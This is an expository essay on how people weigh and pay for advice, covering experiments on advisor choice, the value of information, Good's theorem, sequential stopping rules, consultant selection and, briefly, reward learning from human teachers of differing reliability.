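In the first row, the accurate advisors were right 80% of the time and the others about 60%. Someone who counted each advisor's correct answers over 15 questions with feedback, and always chose the higher scorer, would pick the accurate advisor about 90% of the time. Participants did so 67% of the time. In the dots task without feedback, the accurate advisor agreed with participants on 63% of questions and the other advisor on 54%. Someone who counted agreements over 60 questions would pick the accurate advisor a little over 80% of the time, while participants did so 57% of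 the time.

Participants in the dates task were right only 59% of the time, so the two advisors agreed with them at rates just 4 percentage points apart, or about half an answer over 15 questions. The 45% in that task is therefore not a sign of bad judgment.

In the second row, the preference for the agreeing advisor in the dots task went against the participants' interests. The two advisors were equally accurate, but one agreed with participants on 77% of questions and the other on 52%. A participant could be 90% sure of being right when the less agreeable advisor agreed, compared with 77% when the other did. The 77% agreement rate suggests shared mistakes, but the sign was too weak for participants to notice. Except by luck, an independent advisor agrees with someone who is right 71% of the time on at most 71% of questions. Over 60 questions, the difference is 46 agreements instead of 43,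 which nobody could distinguish from chance.

On average, people without feedback had no preference between the agreeing advisor and the accurate one, although they should have strongly preferred the agreeing one if they simply counted agreements. In the dots task, the agreeing advisor sided with participants 80% of the time whether they were right or wrong, so the advice was worthless. Some participants chose this advisor every time, others always chose the accurate one, and the rest fell in between. Perhaps some noticed that the accurate advisor agreed with them mainly when they were sure of their answers. The preferences could also have been arbitrary. Jaquiery and Yeung found no significant link between how often an advisor agreed with a participant and how strongly the participant preferred that advisor.

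When participants received feedback, they chose the accurate advisor over the one who agreed with them 83% of the time. This is the clearest result of the nine experiments, and it suggests that when people prefer an advisor who agrees with them, it is often because they can't check who is right.

### Whether agreement sells more advice

Some economic theories predict that experts will repeat what most people already believe, even when they privately disagree, because clients will take the agreement as a sign of competence and buy more advice. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested the claim about clients with 307 people in Toulouse.

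Participants guessed the color of a ball from a jar of ten balls, of which six or seven were green and the rest blue. In the simplest version, they had one robot advisor, which was equally likely to be always right or right half the time by chance. The first piece of advice was free. Without learning whether it was right, participants then decided whether to pay 5 points for the same robot's advice about a second ball. A correct guess earned 500 points.

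This is the earlier problem of A and B with a weaker prior opinion. With seven green balls, the chance that the robot is perfect should be 58% after it says "green" and 38% after it says "blue", a gap of about 21 percentage points. Among the 47 participants whom the researchers asked after each first piece of advice, the gap was only 4.8 points. With six green balls, the gap should be 10 points, but the 52 participants in that group showed no significant gap. About half of the participants in the two groups never changed their opinion of the robot, and about one in eight tended to change it in the wrong direction.

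Agreement had no detectable effect on purchases either. With seven green balls, participants should have bought more advice after hearing "green" but not after hearing "blue". After "blue", the robot is 38% likely to be perfect, so its advice is right 69% of the time, while always guessing green is right 70%. With six green balls, they should have bought after either answer. They bought roughly half of the time, whatever the robot had said first. Participants who thought more highly of their robot were no more likely to buy from it.

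Many participants seemed to follow habits instead. Depending on the version, between 22% and 34% either always bought all the available advice or never bought any. The others tended to repeat their previous choice if their last guess had been right, although the previous result was irrelevant because every round had new robots.

Participants used the robot's advice to guess the ball's color, and followed it more often when it was "green" than when it was "blue". But they learned almost nothing about the robot from what they knew about the ball.

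This seems to contradict the dots experiments, in which agreement clearly raised trust. But participants in Toulouse judged each robot by a single answer, while those in the dots task heard from each advisor dozens of times. The robot also agreed with a fact about the jar, while the dots advisors agreed with participants' own judgments. People may like being told they are right without working out what that implies about the advisor. Bregolin and colleagues cite a trial by Schoar and Sun in which people rated financial advice more highly when it matched their own views on investing.

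The researchers did not pay participants for accurate beliefs, so the stated beliefs may also understate what participants could have worked out. In an earlier experiment by Meloso and colleagues, people who were paid for accuracy ranked advisors in the order Bayes' rule implies, though they could also see the true color. The Toulouse result is therefore good evidence that people don't make this inference spontaneously, but weaker evidence that they can't make it at all.

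### Following advice regardless of the record

Advisors have some influence that does not depend on their track records. In *Disentangling the contribution of individual and social learning processes in human advice-taking*, Pereg, Hertz and colleagues (2024) asked 153 people to choose repeatedly between two cards, each with a hidden and slowly changing chance of giving a reward. A virtual teacher picked the better card 63% of the time on average. Software generated the teacher's choice on every trial but showed it to participants on only 60% of them. Participants chose the teacher's card 66% of the time when they could see the advice and 48% when they couldn't.

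The effect was there the first time participants saw a new teacher's advice. That much is sensible, since they knew nothing about the cards yet and the instructions said that the teacher was familiar with the game. But part of the effect seems to have persisted whatever the teacher's record. In the model that best predicted participants' choices, the value they gave to an advised card was roughly

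0.7 × learned value of the card + 0.3 × learned value of following the teacher + 0.2

where a reward counts as 1. The error-driven rule updates the two learned values after each outcome. The final 0.2 is a fixed bonus for any advised card, which a Bayesian would give up once the teacher proved useless. The tendency to follow advice was also fairly stable within each person, with a correlation of 0.73 between two sessions on consecutive days. It was weaker when a lottery wheel took the teacher's place.

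Feedback may not remove the advantage that advice gives an option if the advice also changes how people see the feedback. In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice*, Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues (2011) found that one piece of advice, given before people started learning, had a lasting influence on their choices. The best explanation was that people valued outcomes from the recommended option more highly than the same outcomes from other options. In simulations, valuing outcomes this way earned more than only starting with higher expectations of the recommended option, so it may be useful when advice is usually good.

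Pereg and colleagues' participants may have followed advice more readily than egocentric discounting would suggest because they did not commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In most studies of discounting, participants do commit to one first, and it can act as an anchor.

An advisor's behavior toward other people can matter too. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reports five studies with 1,599 people. In four of them, the advisor had first played a game in which they could give a partner either one or all of their ten points. The partner received triple the amount given and could later return some of it, so giving all ten was a sign of trust. Participants then estimated the average of 100 numbers, or did a similar task, with the advisor's help.

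In one study, participants saw five of 100 numbers and the advisor saw 20, so the best weight of advice was 0.83. Participants gave a weight of 0.65 to advisors who had trusted them and 0.45 to advisors who had not, although the advice was identical. They also thought the trusting advisors had been accurate more often. When participants had only watched the advisor trust or distrust someone else, the weights were 0.62 and 0.51, so returning a favor can't be the whole explanation.

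Other participants in the same study took advice from someone who had not played the game and gave it a weight of about 0.6. Distrust therefore seems to have lowered the weight more than trust raised it, although these participants had just been trusted or distrusted by another person.

A Bayesian would have ignored how much the advisor trusted other people, because it was unrelated to how many numbers the advisor had seen, which participants already knew. In another study, participants came closer to the best weight of 0.72 when a better-informed advisor showed trust. When the advisor knew less than they did and the best weight was 0.31, participants gave a trusting advisor too much weight and a distrusting one about the right weight. Outside the laboratory, people who treat others with trust may also be less likely to deceive, which would be a reason to listen to them, but these advisors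 earned more by being accurate and had nothing to gain from misleading anyone.

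## What an opinion is worth before it is bought

To put a price on advice before hearing it, the decision-maker can calculate its value, the expected gain from deciding with it instead of without it:

value of advice = Σ P(r) × (best expected payoff after report r) − (best expected payoff now)

The sum covers every report r that the advisor might give, and P(r) is the probability of hearing it. If the fee is in the same units as the payoff, the advice is worth buying when its value exceeds the fee.

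Suppose a right decision pays 100, a wrong one pays nothing, and you are already 80% sure that the answer is yes. You could ask a colleague who is right 70% of the time. The colleague has a 62% chance of saying yes, which would make you 90% sure, and a 38% chance of saying no, which would still leave you 63% sure of yes. You would choose yes in both cases and be right 80% of the time, just as you would without asking. The opinion would change your confidence but not your decision, so it would be worth nothing to you.

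In general, advice is worth nothing if the same choice would be best after every possible report. When both errors cost the same and the advisor is equally accurate whichever answer is true, there is a shortcut. If your confidence in your present choice is c and the advisor's accuracy is p, then

value of advice = stake × (p − c) if p is greater than c, and 0 otherwise

You are already right 80% of the time, so the expert, who is right 90% of the time, is worth 10 to you. Even a perfect advisor would be worth only 20.

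In the Toulouse experiment of Bregolin and colleagues, a correct guess earned 500 points. By the same formula, advice from a robot that had first said "green" when the jar held seven green balls was worth about 46 points, but it cost only 5.

### Prices in the running example

In the running example, the decision-maker starts at even odds, so a guess is worth 50. The table shows how much each further opinion adds, averaged over everything the earlier advisors might have said.

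| Already consulted | Accuracy so far | Value of adding the expert | Value of adding a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| One colleague | 70% | 20 | 0 |
| Two colleagues | 70% | 20 | 8.4 |
| Three colleagues | 78.4% | 12.6 | – |
| Expert | 90% | – | 0 |
| Expert and one colleague | 90% | – | 0 |
| Expert and two colleagues | 90% | – | 1 |

The second colleague's opinion adds nothing because, if it contradicts the first, the decision-maker is back at even odds and can do no better than follow either one. The third opinion matters only when the first two disagree, which happens 42% of the time. A 70% accurate opinion is then worth 20, so the third is worth 0.42 × 20 = 8.4.

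If three colleagues have given their opinions and all agree, the expert's opinion is worth nothing, because the decision-maker is already 93% sure and the expert is right only 90% of the time. But the colleagues split two to one 63% of the time, which leaves the decision-maker only 70% sure. The expert's opinion is then worth 20, so its average value is 12.6.

The four opinions together are worth 41, whatever the order. If the expert comes first, the expert adds 40 and the colleagues add 1. If the colleagues come first, they add 28.4 and the expert adds 12.6. An advisor's worth therefore depends on who else the decision-maker will hear.

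This matters once advisors charge fees. Suppose only the colleagues are available and each charges 10. One opinion alone is worth 20, but all three together are worth 28.4 and cost 30. It is better to buy only one, for a profit of 10.

### Substitutes and complements

Two opinions are substitutes if hearing one lowers the average value of the other, and complements if hearing one raises it. The expert and a colleague are substitutes, since the colleague is worth 20 alone and nothing after the expert. But once the decision-maker has heard one colleague, the other two are complements, because either alone would add nothing and both together add 8.4. After the expert, one or two colleagues add nothing, but all three together are worth 1. Someone who considers them one at a time will therefore conclude that none is worth even a small fee.

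Weak advisors can be complements too. Suppose three colleagues who are each right 70% of the time have already given their opinions, and two others are right 65% and 60% of the time. Neither newcomer alone could change the decision, but together they raise its accuracy from 78.4% to 79.6%, so the pair is worth 1.2 percentage points. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove in *Are Two Better than One?* that adding two independent voters to a group that decides by simple majority always improves its accuracy if their log-odds weights add up to more than the best existing member's. Here the newcomers' weights total 1.02, and each colleague's is 0.85. The newcomers change the result only when the original group is split by one vote and both of them side with the minority.

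Choosing advisors by what each is worth alone can therefore give you the wrong set. As before, Advisor A is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a problem, and Advisor B never misses a real problem but raises a false alarm in half of the harmless cases. With even odds and equal costs for both errors, A is worth 30 and B is worth 25. Suppose there are two advisors of each type, all of whom err independently, and you can afford two opinions.

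| Pair | Accuracy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Two of type A | 80% | 30 |
| One of each type | 85% | 35 |
| Two of type B | 87.5% | 37.5 |

The two advisors with the highest individual values make the worst pair. A second A adds nothing, for the same reason that a second colleague adds nothing. A second B is useful because an answer of "harmless" from either B settles the question, and getting that answer is more likely with two Bs than with one.

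Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) show in *All Substitution Is Local* that if advisors err independently and no answer from one would change the decision, hearing that advisor never lowers the value of hearing another, and may raise it.

Their numerical example fits a doctor who must treat disease 1, treat disease 2 or treat neither. One specialist has some evidence about disease 1 and another has some about disease 2. The patient has a 9% chance of disease 1, an 18% chance of disease 2 and a 73% chance of neither. By itself, the first specialist's answer can't change the decision to treat neither, so it is worth nothing. But it raises the value of the second specialist's answer by 25% on average. If the first specialist says the patient probably doesn't have disease 1, the main remaining question is whether the patient has disease 2, which the second specialist can help answer.

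If the chances are instead 42%, 42% and 17%, either specialist's opinion is worth 2.5 on its own, on a scale where the best outcome scores 12. After hearing one, the doctor should value the other at only 0.09 on average. With these chances, the doctor mainly needs to know which of the two diseases to treat, and either specialist can help with that.

An opinion that could change the decision doesn't always make the next one less valuable. At chances of 25%, 17% and 58%, the first specialist's opinion could change the decision, yet hearing it more than doubles the value of the second specialist's. Checking whether the first opinion could change the decision can rule out substitution but can't establish it, so a buyer still has to calculate the value of the whole set.

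### Why free advice can't hurt, and when it can

Free advice can't have negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 paper, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer an estimate of a horse's chances based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct for the evidence behind it.

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes Good's proof and its forerunners. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note published long after his death, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954.

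The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let f(j,k) be the probability of report k multiplied by the expected payoff of choice j after that report. Someone who decides without the advice must make one choice for all reports, while someone who hears it can choose separately after each:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The left side can't be smaller than the right, because a person who hears the advice can still make the same choice every time. The two sides are equal only if one choice is best after every report, in which case the advice is worthless.

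The theorem is about expected payoffs, so free advice may still mislead on a particular occasion. The theorem also depends on several premises, and advice can do harm when one of them fails.

One premise is that the advice takes no time, attention or money. Once the expert has answered, a single colleague's opinion is worth nothing, so even a minute spent on it is wasted.

The value of advice also depends on whether the decision-maker uses it correctly. If someone who has heard the expert adds two colleagues' free opinions and follows the simple majority, her accuracy falls from 90% to 86.8%, so the extra opinions are worth −3.2 percentage points. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows that overreacting to a report can also do harm. In his example, an action gains 20 if a claim is true and loses 30 if it is false, so a person should act only if she is more than 60%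 sure. She starts at 50%, and a favorable report should make her 56% sure. If it makes her 63% sure instead, she acts when she shouldn't, and the free report lowers her average payoff by 1.7.

Underreacting is safer. According to Whitmeyer, someone who moves only part of the way from the starting probability to the correct one is never worse off, on average, than with no advice. But more detailed advice can leave her worse off than less detailed advice. Suppose she starts at 50% and always moves half of the way. A report that should make her 75% sure makes her 63% sure, so she rightly acts. If a more detailed report splits this case into two, in which she should be 63% or 88% sure, she becomes only 56% or 69% sure. She then acts only in the second case, and her expected payoff falls from 5 to 4.6.

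Someone who discounts advice egocentrically underreacts to it, which usually wastes the advice rather than making it harmful. Someone who treats three copies of the same memo as three independent opinions overreacts, and may be better off not reading them.

Good also assumed that people maximize expected utility, weighting how much they want each outcome by its probability. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a common pattern of preferences that breaks this rule. Suppose a lottery draws a number from 1 to 100. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays nothing on 1, $5 million on 2–11 and $1 million on 12–100. Yet they prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on 2–11 and nothing otherwise over one that pays $1 million on 1–11 and nothing otherwise.

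If they first learned that the number was 11 or lower, they would face the same choice in both lotteries, between a certain $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Whichever they then preferred would contradict their original preference in one of the lotteries. If the number was above 11, their choice would make no difference. So in at least one of the lotteries, they have a reason to avoid the free information. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are irrational.

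Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample concerns a person who can't tell exactly what she has learned. The hand of an unmarked clock points to one of 60 positions, and a glance narrows it down to the right position and its two neighbors. She can bet on an odd or an even position for 60 cents, and a winning bet pays $1. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so she would do better not to look.

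Many philosophers would reject the example's assumption that she can't work out that the true position is the middle one. The example is also unlikely to matter when an advisor says a plain "yes" or "no", though it might when the listener is trying to interpret an advisor's tone of voice.

The most important premise for someone with human advisors is that getting the information doesn't change what other people do. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) mentions games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player is worse off for seeing the first player's move. For example, suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and one sees that the other has already driven onto it. The driver who sees this has to wait. If the other driver had known that this one wasn't looking, they might have given way.

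Early information can also change what an advisor reports. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) studies a listener and an informed advisor who both see some evidence before the advisor speaks. This can leave the listener worse off, because the advisor may then reveal less. The early evidence can't hurt the listener when the listener cares only about the decision and there are two possible truths, as in the running example, provided the listener and advisor settle on the pattern of communication that is best for the listener. Whitmeyer also cites a 1991 result by Neyman that information can't hurt a player if the other players don't know the player has it. A client with a self-interested advisor may therefore benefit from keeping a second opinion secret. Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, in which advisors exaggerated, also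 suggest this.

### When a little information is worth nothing

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984, in *Bayesian Models in Economic Theory*, edited by M. Boyer and R. E. Kihlstrom) that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee explain in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000) that in that case, if a larger amount is useful, information must have increasing returns over some range.

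The table shows how the value of one advisor grows with the advisor's accuracy in three situations. In the last column, the decision-maker has to state a probability and loses 100 times its squared error.

| Advisor's accuracy | Yes-or-no choice at even odds | Yes-or-no choice when already 80% sure | Stating a probability, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
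| 70% | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 90% | 40 | 10 | 16 |

Someone who is already 80% sure gets nothing from an advisor until the advisor's accuracy passes 80%. In the last column, even a slight improvement on guessing has some value, but very little, and doubling the advisor's advantage over a coin toss quadruples that value. At even odds, each percentage point of accuracy above 50% adds the same value. This case is an exception to the result because the two options are tied, so the slightest evidence is enough to decide between them.

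A cheap but weak advisor is often a bad buy for someone who already leans one way, but many of them together may be a good one. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 and a wrong one nothing. You are 80% sure of your answer and can consult independent advisors who are each right 60% of the time. Up to three advisors are worth nothing, because you would keep your answer even if they all disagreed with you. Four are worth 0.5, ten are worth 3.3 and twenty are worth 7.4. At a fee of 0.30 each, four would cost more than they are worth, while twenty would cost 6 and leave a profit of 1.4.

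This works only if the advisors err independently. If all twenty relied on one report that was right 70% of the time, their opinions would be worth nothing to you, since even the report couldn't change your decision.

Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged that their result depends on how the amount of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far beliefs are expected to move, and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful information available for each amount. The first small amount of information then always has positive marginal value, and further amounts never bring increasing returns. If the decision-maker gets the least useful information instead, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

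Two weak advisors can give about the same amount of information but differ in value. Suppose one always answers and is right 56% of the time, while the other says "I don't know" 99% of the time and is always right otherwise. For someone who is already 80% sure, both give about the same amount of information by a standard measure, the expected reduction in entropy. The first advisor is worth nothing to that person, because neither answer could change the decision. The second is worth 0.2, because a perfect answer is worth 20 and comes once in a hundred times. Someone with a firm opinion who can pay only a little is therefore better off with an advisor who occasionally gives a conclusive reason to change it.

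## Whom to ask next and when to stop

Buying opinions one at a time is cheaper than buying them together, because the decision-maker can stop once further answers can't change the decision. In the running example, suppose the expert, who is right 90% of the time, has already answered. The three colleagues, each right 70% of the time, can overrule the expert only if all three disagree, so the decision-maker can stop as soon as one colleague agrees.

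Under this plan, the decision-maker always asks the first colleague, asks the second 34% of the time and asks the third 13% of the time. That is 1.47 colleagues on average instead of three, and the decision is still right 91% of the time. If a right decision is worth 100, the colleagues' opinions are together worth 1. Because the decision-maker pays fewer fees on average, the break-even fee per colleague rises from 0.33 to 0.68.

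The highest fee worth paying also changes as colleagues give their opinions. Once one colleague has disagreed with the expert, asking more colleagues is worthwhile at any fee up to 2.1 per opinion. If two have disagreed, the third opinion alone is worth 7.7.

The best order depends on the fees. Someone who starts with the colleagues can skip the expert when all three agree and skip the third colleague when the first two disagree. This plan also gives 91% accuracy, but it requires an average of 2.58 colleagues and needs the expert only 63% of the time. It is cheaper than starting with the expert if the expert charges more than three times as much as a colleague. For example, if the expert charges 10 and each colleague charges 1, the colleagues are worth asking only before the expert. Starting with them leaves 82.1 after fees, compared with 80 for consulting only the expert.

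### Wald's test

Suppose you can ask any number of advisors. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the standard rule for this case. After each answer, you update the log-odds of yes as in the weighted vote. You choose yes if the total reaches an upper boundary, choose no if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise ask another advisor. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other rule with error rates as low needs fewer opinions on average.

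If every advisor is equally accurate and you start at even odds, a "yes" and a "no" cancel out, so you only need to track the lead of one answer over the other. Ten yeses and eight noes are as convincing as two yeses and no noes. Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, show how to use the fee and the stake to find the best lead at which to stop. Their proof turns any stopping rule into a fixed-lead rule one step at a time and shows that no step raises the combined cost of errors and fees.

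The table applies their formulas to advisors who are each right 70% of the time, when a right decision pays 100 and a wrong one pays nothing.

| Stop when one answer leads by | Accuracy | Average number of opinions | Fees at which this lead is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 | 5.9 to 20 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 3.4 | 2.8 to 5.9 |
| 3 | 92.7% | 6.4 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 9.3 | 0.66 to 1.4 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 12.1 | 0.30 to 0.66 |

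Only the ratio of the fee to the stake matters, so doubling the stake has the same effect as halving the fee. The best lead at which to stop doesn't depend on how much you have already spent. Someone who has heard 20 opinions and is back at a tie should go on as if they had just started.

At a fee of 1, someone who has to choose the number of advisors in advance does best to ask 11. Their majority is right 92.2% of the time, which leaves 81.2 after fees. Someone who asks one at a time and stops at a lead of 4 is right 96.7% of the time and has 87.4 left. But the number of opinions needed is then less predictable. Stopping at a lead of 3, for example, takes 6.4 opinions on average, with a 6% chance of needing more than 13.

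A buyer who considers only the next opinion will stop too early. After one colleague has answered, a second opinion alone can't change the decision, so this buyer stops at a lead of 1. At a fee of 3 per opinion, that leaves an average of 67 after fees, compared with 74.1 for stopping at a lead of 2.

People often choose a level of confidence, such as 95%, and ask for advice until they reach it. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026), on experiments comparing two versions of a product, points out that choosing error rates implies a ratio of losses to sampling costs. With advisors who are right 70% of the time, reaching 95% requires a lead of 4. Waiting for that lead is sensible if an opinion costs about 1% of the stake but wasteful if it costs 5%.

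When one mistake is worse than the other, the boundaries for stopping lie on either side of the belief at which both choices are equally good. If a wrong yes does ten times as much harm as a wrong no, that belief is a 91% chance that yes is right. Someone who is 91% sure of yes may therefore have good reason to keep asking.

With more than two possible answers, the exact boundaries are hard to calculate. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes a rule that compares every pair of answers and uses thresholds proportional to the loss from a mistake divided by the fee. The rule is nearly optimal when fees are small. Halving the fee doubles the likelihood ratio that an answer must reach against each alternative.

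### Choosing among different advisors

If the advisors differ, the decision-maker has to choose both whether to go on and whom to ask. Cornfeld, Lehrer and Solan (2024), in *Choosing a consultant in a dynamic investment problem*, study an investor with two possible projects, only one of which will be profitable. The investor can consult any of several consultants, each as often as she likes, for the same fee c. If both projects pay 1 when they succeed, and p is her probability that the first is the profitable one, the value of her position is

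V(p) = max { p, 1 − p, maxⱼ [ Σₛ Pⱼ(s) × V(p after answer s from consultant j) − c ] }

The first two terms are the expected payoffs from investing in either project now. The third is the value of paying the best consultant, hearing the answer and continuing optimally from the new belief. V appears on both sides of the equation because the value of asking depends on what the investor will do afterward. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a rough guess for V and applying the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

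The investor can work out a simple bound on when to stop without a computer. Even perfect advice can't be worth more than the remaining chance of a mistake, so she should never pay for another opinion once that chance is below the fee c. If the fee is 1% of the stake, she should stop by the time she is 99% confident, and usually earlier.

In Cornfeld and colleagues' main example, the fee is 0.01. Consultant 1 always answers and is right 80% of the time. Consultant 2 often doesn't answer, but is right about 95% of the time when it does.

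| Investor's probability that the first project is the profitable one | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025 | Invest in the second project |
| 0.025 to 0.088 | Ask consultant 1 |
| 0.088 to 0.367 | Ask consultant 2 |
| 0.367 to 0.633 | Ask either |
| 0.633 to 0.912 | Ask consultant 2 |
| 0.912 to 0.975 | Ask consultant 1 |
| Above 0.975 | Invest in the first project |

Suppose the investor is 80% sure of the first project. Agreement from consultant 1 would make her 94% sure, which isn't enough to stop, while agreement from consultant 2 would make her almost 99% sure, so she could invest. If she is already 95% sure, agreement from either consultant is enough, and consultant 1 always answers. So the less accurate consultant is the better choice for someone who needs only a little more confirmation.

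The paper's figures for consultant 2, a 66% chance of an answer and a 34% chance of none, are probably swapped. With the figures as printed, consultant 2 would be the better choice at 95% too, and the investor should not stop at 97.5%. The ranges do fit a consultant who answers 34% of the time. The example still shows that the best consultant can change with the investor's belief.

Such switching isn't always useful. In *A Sequential Testing Problem with Signal Control* (2025), a tester can adjust the signal during the test, but the best setting stays the same throughout. Cornfeld and colleagues also find that an investor who starts at even odds can stick with one consultant if each consultant is either an "estimator", who always answers but is sometimes wrong, or a "revealer", who is never wrong but often has no answer.

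Their main theorem is about consultants who, whichever project is profitable, sometimes reveal it for certain. If the fee is low enough, every optimal plan uses such a consultant at least once. At a fee of c per consultation, a consultant who reveals the truth with probability t does so after 1/t consultations on average, at an average cost of c/t. Ordinary consultants always leave some chance of error. As the fee falls, it becomes worth reducing that chance further, so the best plan using only ordinary consultants requires more and more consultations. Eventually that plan costs more than consulting someone who can reveal the truth until they do.

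The fee may have to be extremely low, though. Suppose a decision is worth $1 million, both options are equally likely to be right, and an ordinary consultant is right 80% of the time. A revealer who settles the question 5% of the time is worth using only if each consultation costs less than about 14 cents. At higher fees, the ordinary consultant is the better choice, because an average of 18 independent answers reduces the chance of error to one in four million. If the revealer settles the question 25% of the time, the limit rises to about $56,000.

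In the model, each consultation gives fresh evidence, even from the same consultant. This assumption is reasonable for some laboratory tests, but a person asked the same question twice will usually give the same answer. For human advisors, it makes more sense to treat each "consultant" as a large group of similar people who err independently.

### Cheap advisors or accurate ones

Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, compare sources of information for someone who buys many independent opinions at once. They give each source an efficiency index ρ between 0 and 1, where lower is better. For an advisor who is right with probability p whichever answer is true, the index is

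ρ = 2√(p(1 − p))

With n such advisors, the gap between the value of their advice and the value of knowing the truth shrinks roughly in proportion to ρⁿ/√n. The exact formulas do not cover plain yes-or-no answers, because those always change the log-odds in equal steps, but the gap for such answers still shrinks at the rate ρⁿ.

We can therefore compare fees by an advisor's information per unit of cost, which is −ln ρ divided by the fee. For someone who buys one opinion at a time, the measure is instead (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)), the average progress per opinion toward the correct boundary in Wald's test, divided by the fee. The table shows what each advisor is worth by these measures, as a multiple of a 70% accurate advisor's fee, starting from even odds.

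| Advisor's accuracy | ρ | If you buy one opinion | If you buy a large batch | If you buy many, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 2 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

A single opinion from the expert is worth only twice a colleague's fee. But it takes a majority vote of nine colleagues to match one expert's accuracy, and of 21 to match a majority vote of three experts. A weak advisor who charges half as much as a better one is therefore a good deal only for someone who will buy very few opinions.

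For large batches, the index ranks almost any two sources the same way for every decision-maker, whatever their stakes and prior beliefs. This makes it much easier to compare advisors who make different kinds of mistakes. We saw earlier that the choice between a single opinion from Advisor A, who is right 80% of the time, and one from Advisor B, who raises many false alarms but never misses a real problem, depends on the cost of each mistake. But ten independent advisors like B will all raise a false alarm in only about 0.1% of harmless cases, while a majority of nine like A is wrong 2% of the time. B's conclusive answers fall outside Moscarini and Smith's assumptions, but decision-makers agree for the same reason, which is that the source whose errors disappear faster is eventually better as the batch grows.

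When there are more than two possible answers, the value of a large batch of opinions depends on how well it separates the two answers that are hardest to tell apart. A detective with five suspects and a budget for many opinions should therefore look for advisors who can distinguish the two most easily confused suspects.

Moscarini and Smith also show that demand for information grows only logarithmically as its price falls. The best batch is 11 colleagues if each charges 1 and 31 if each charges 0.1, so a tenfold cut in the fee less than triples the number of opinions worth buying. At the same fee, fewer opinions are worth buying when the advisors are better. If advisors are right 90% of the time and charge 1 each, the best batch is three.

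The main reason to buy opinions in a batch is to save time. If each reviewer takes a month, an editor who asks them one at a time might wait three months to avoid requesting one more review. Moscarini and Smith cite their own earlier result that buying all the opinions at once can be optimal even when the buyer could buy them gradually, if delay reduces the payoff and each further opinion costs the same.

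### When asking also tests the advisor

So far, the decision-maker has known how reliable each advisor is. When this is unknown, each consultation may also provide information about the advisor that is useful for later questions. The decision-maker then has to divide the questions between testing advisors whose reliability is uncertain and using the one who currently seems best.

Suppose you have 100 questions, can ask one advisor about each, and learn the correct answer afterward. Your usual advisor is right 75% of the time. A new advisor is equally likely to be right 90% or 55% of the time, which averages 72.5%. For a single question, your usual advisor is the better choice. But if you try the new advisor on the first ten questions, and keep that advisor only if at least eight answers are right, you can expect about 80 right answers instead of 75. During the trial, you get a quarter of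 a right answer less on average than you would from your usual advisor. If only a few questions were left, the trial wouldn't be worthwhile, because you would have too few chances to use what you learned.

Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The buyer hears only from the advisors consulted, whereas in the weighted majority method the decision-maker hears every advisor on every question. A buyer who drops a good advisor after an unlucky start may therefore never discover the mistake.

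Thompson sampling is a common way to choose whom to ask next. For each advisor, the decision-maker draws a random accuracy from the range that the advisor's record makes plausible, then chooses as if the draws were correct. An advisor with a short record will sometimes get a high draw and be asked. As the record grows, the draws vary less, and the decision-maker rarely asks a poor advisor.

### Teachers of different quality

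*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) applies these ideas to machine-learning systems that learn what people value from human feedback. Such systems usually treat all feedback as if it came from one person. In the paper's "hidden utility bandit", the system can choose among teachers who share the same values but differ in cost and in how often they make mistakes.

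At each step, the system either takes an action or pays a teacher to compare two items. An action produces an item whose value the system receives but can't see. A teacher with rationality β prefers the first item to the second with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in value))

A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better item. The system gives up some immediate value whenever it stops to ask.

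A less reliable teacher is sometimes more informative. Suppose the system needs to know whether one item is better than another by 1 point or by 3. A nearly perfect teacher prefers the better item every time in both cases, so the system can't learn the size of the gap from its answers. A teacher with β = 0.5 prefers the better item 62% of the time when the gap is 1 point and 82% of the time when it is 3.

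*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) had already studied how to choose among teachers whose rationality is known. Its method picks the teacher whose next answer would most reduce the expected error. The newer method, active teacher selection, looks several steps ahead and also decides when to stop asking and act. It keeps a probability for each possible set of values and simulates many possible futures before each step.

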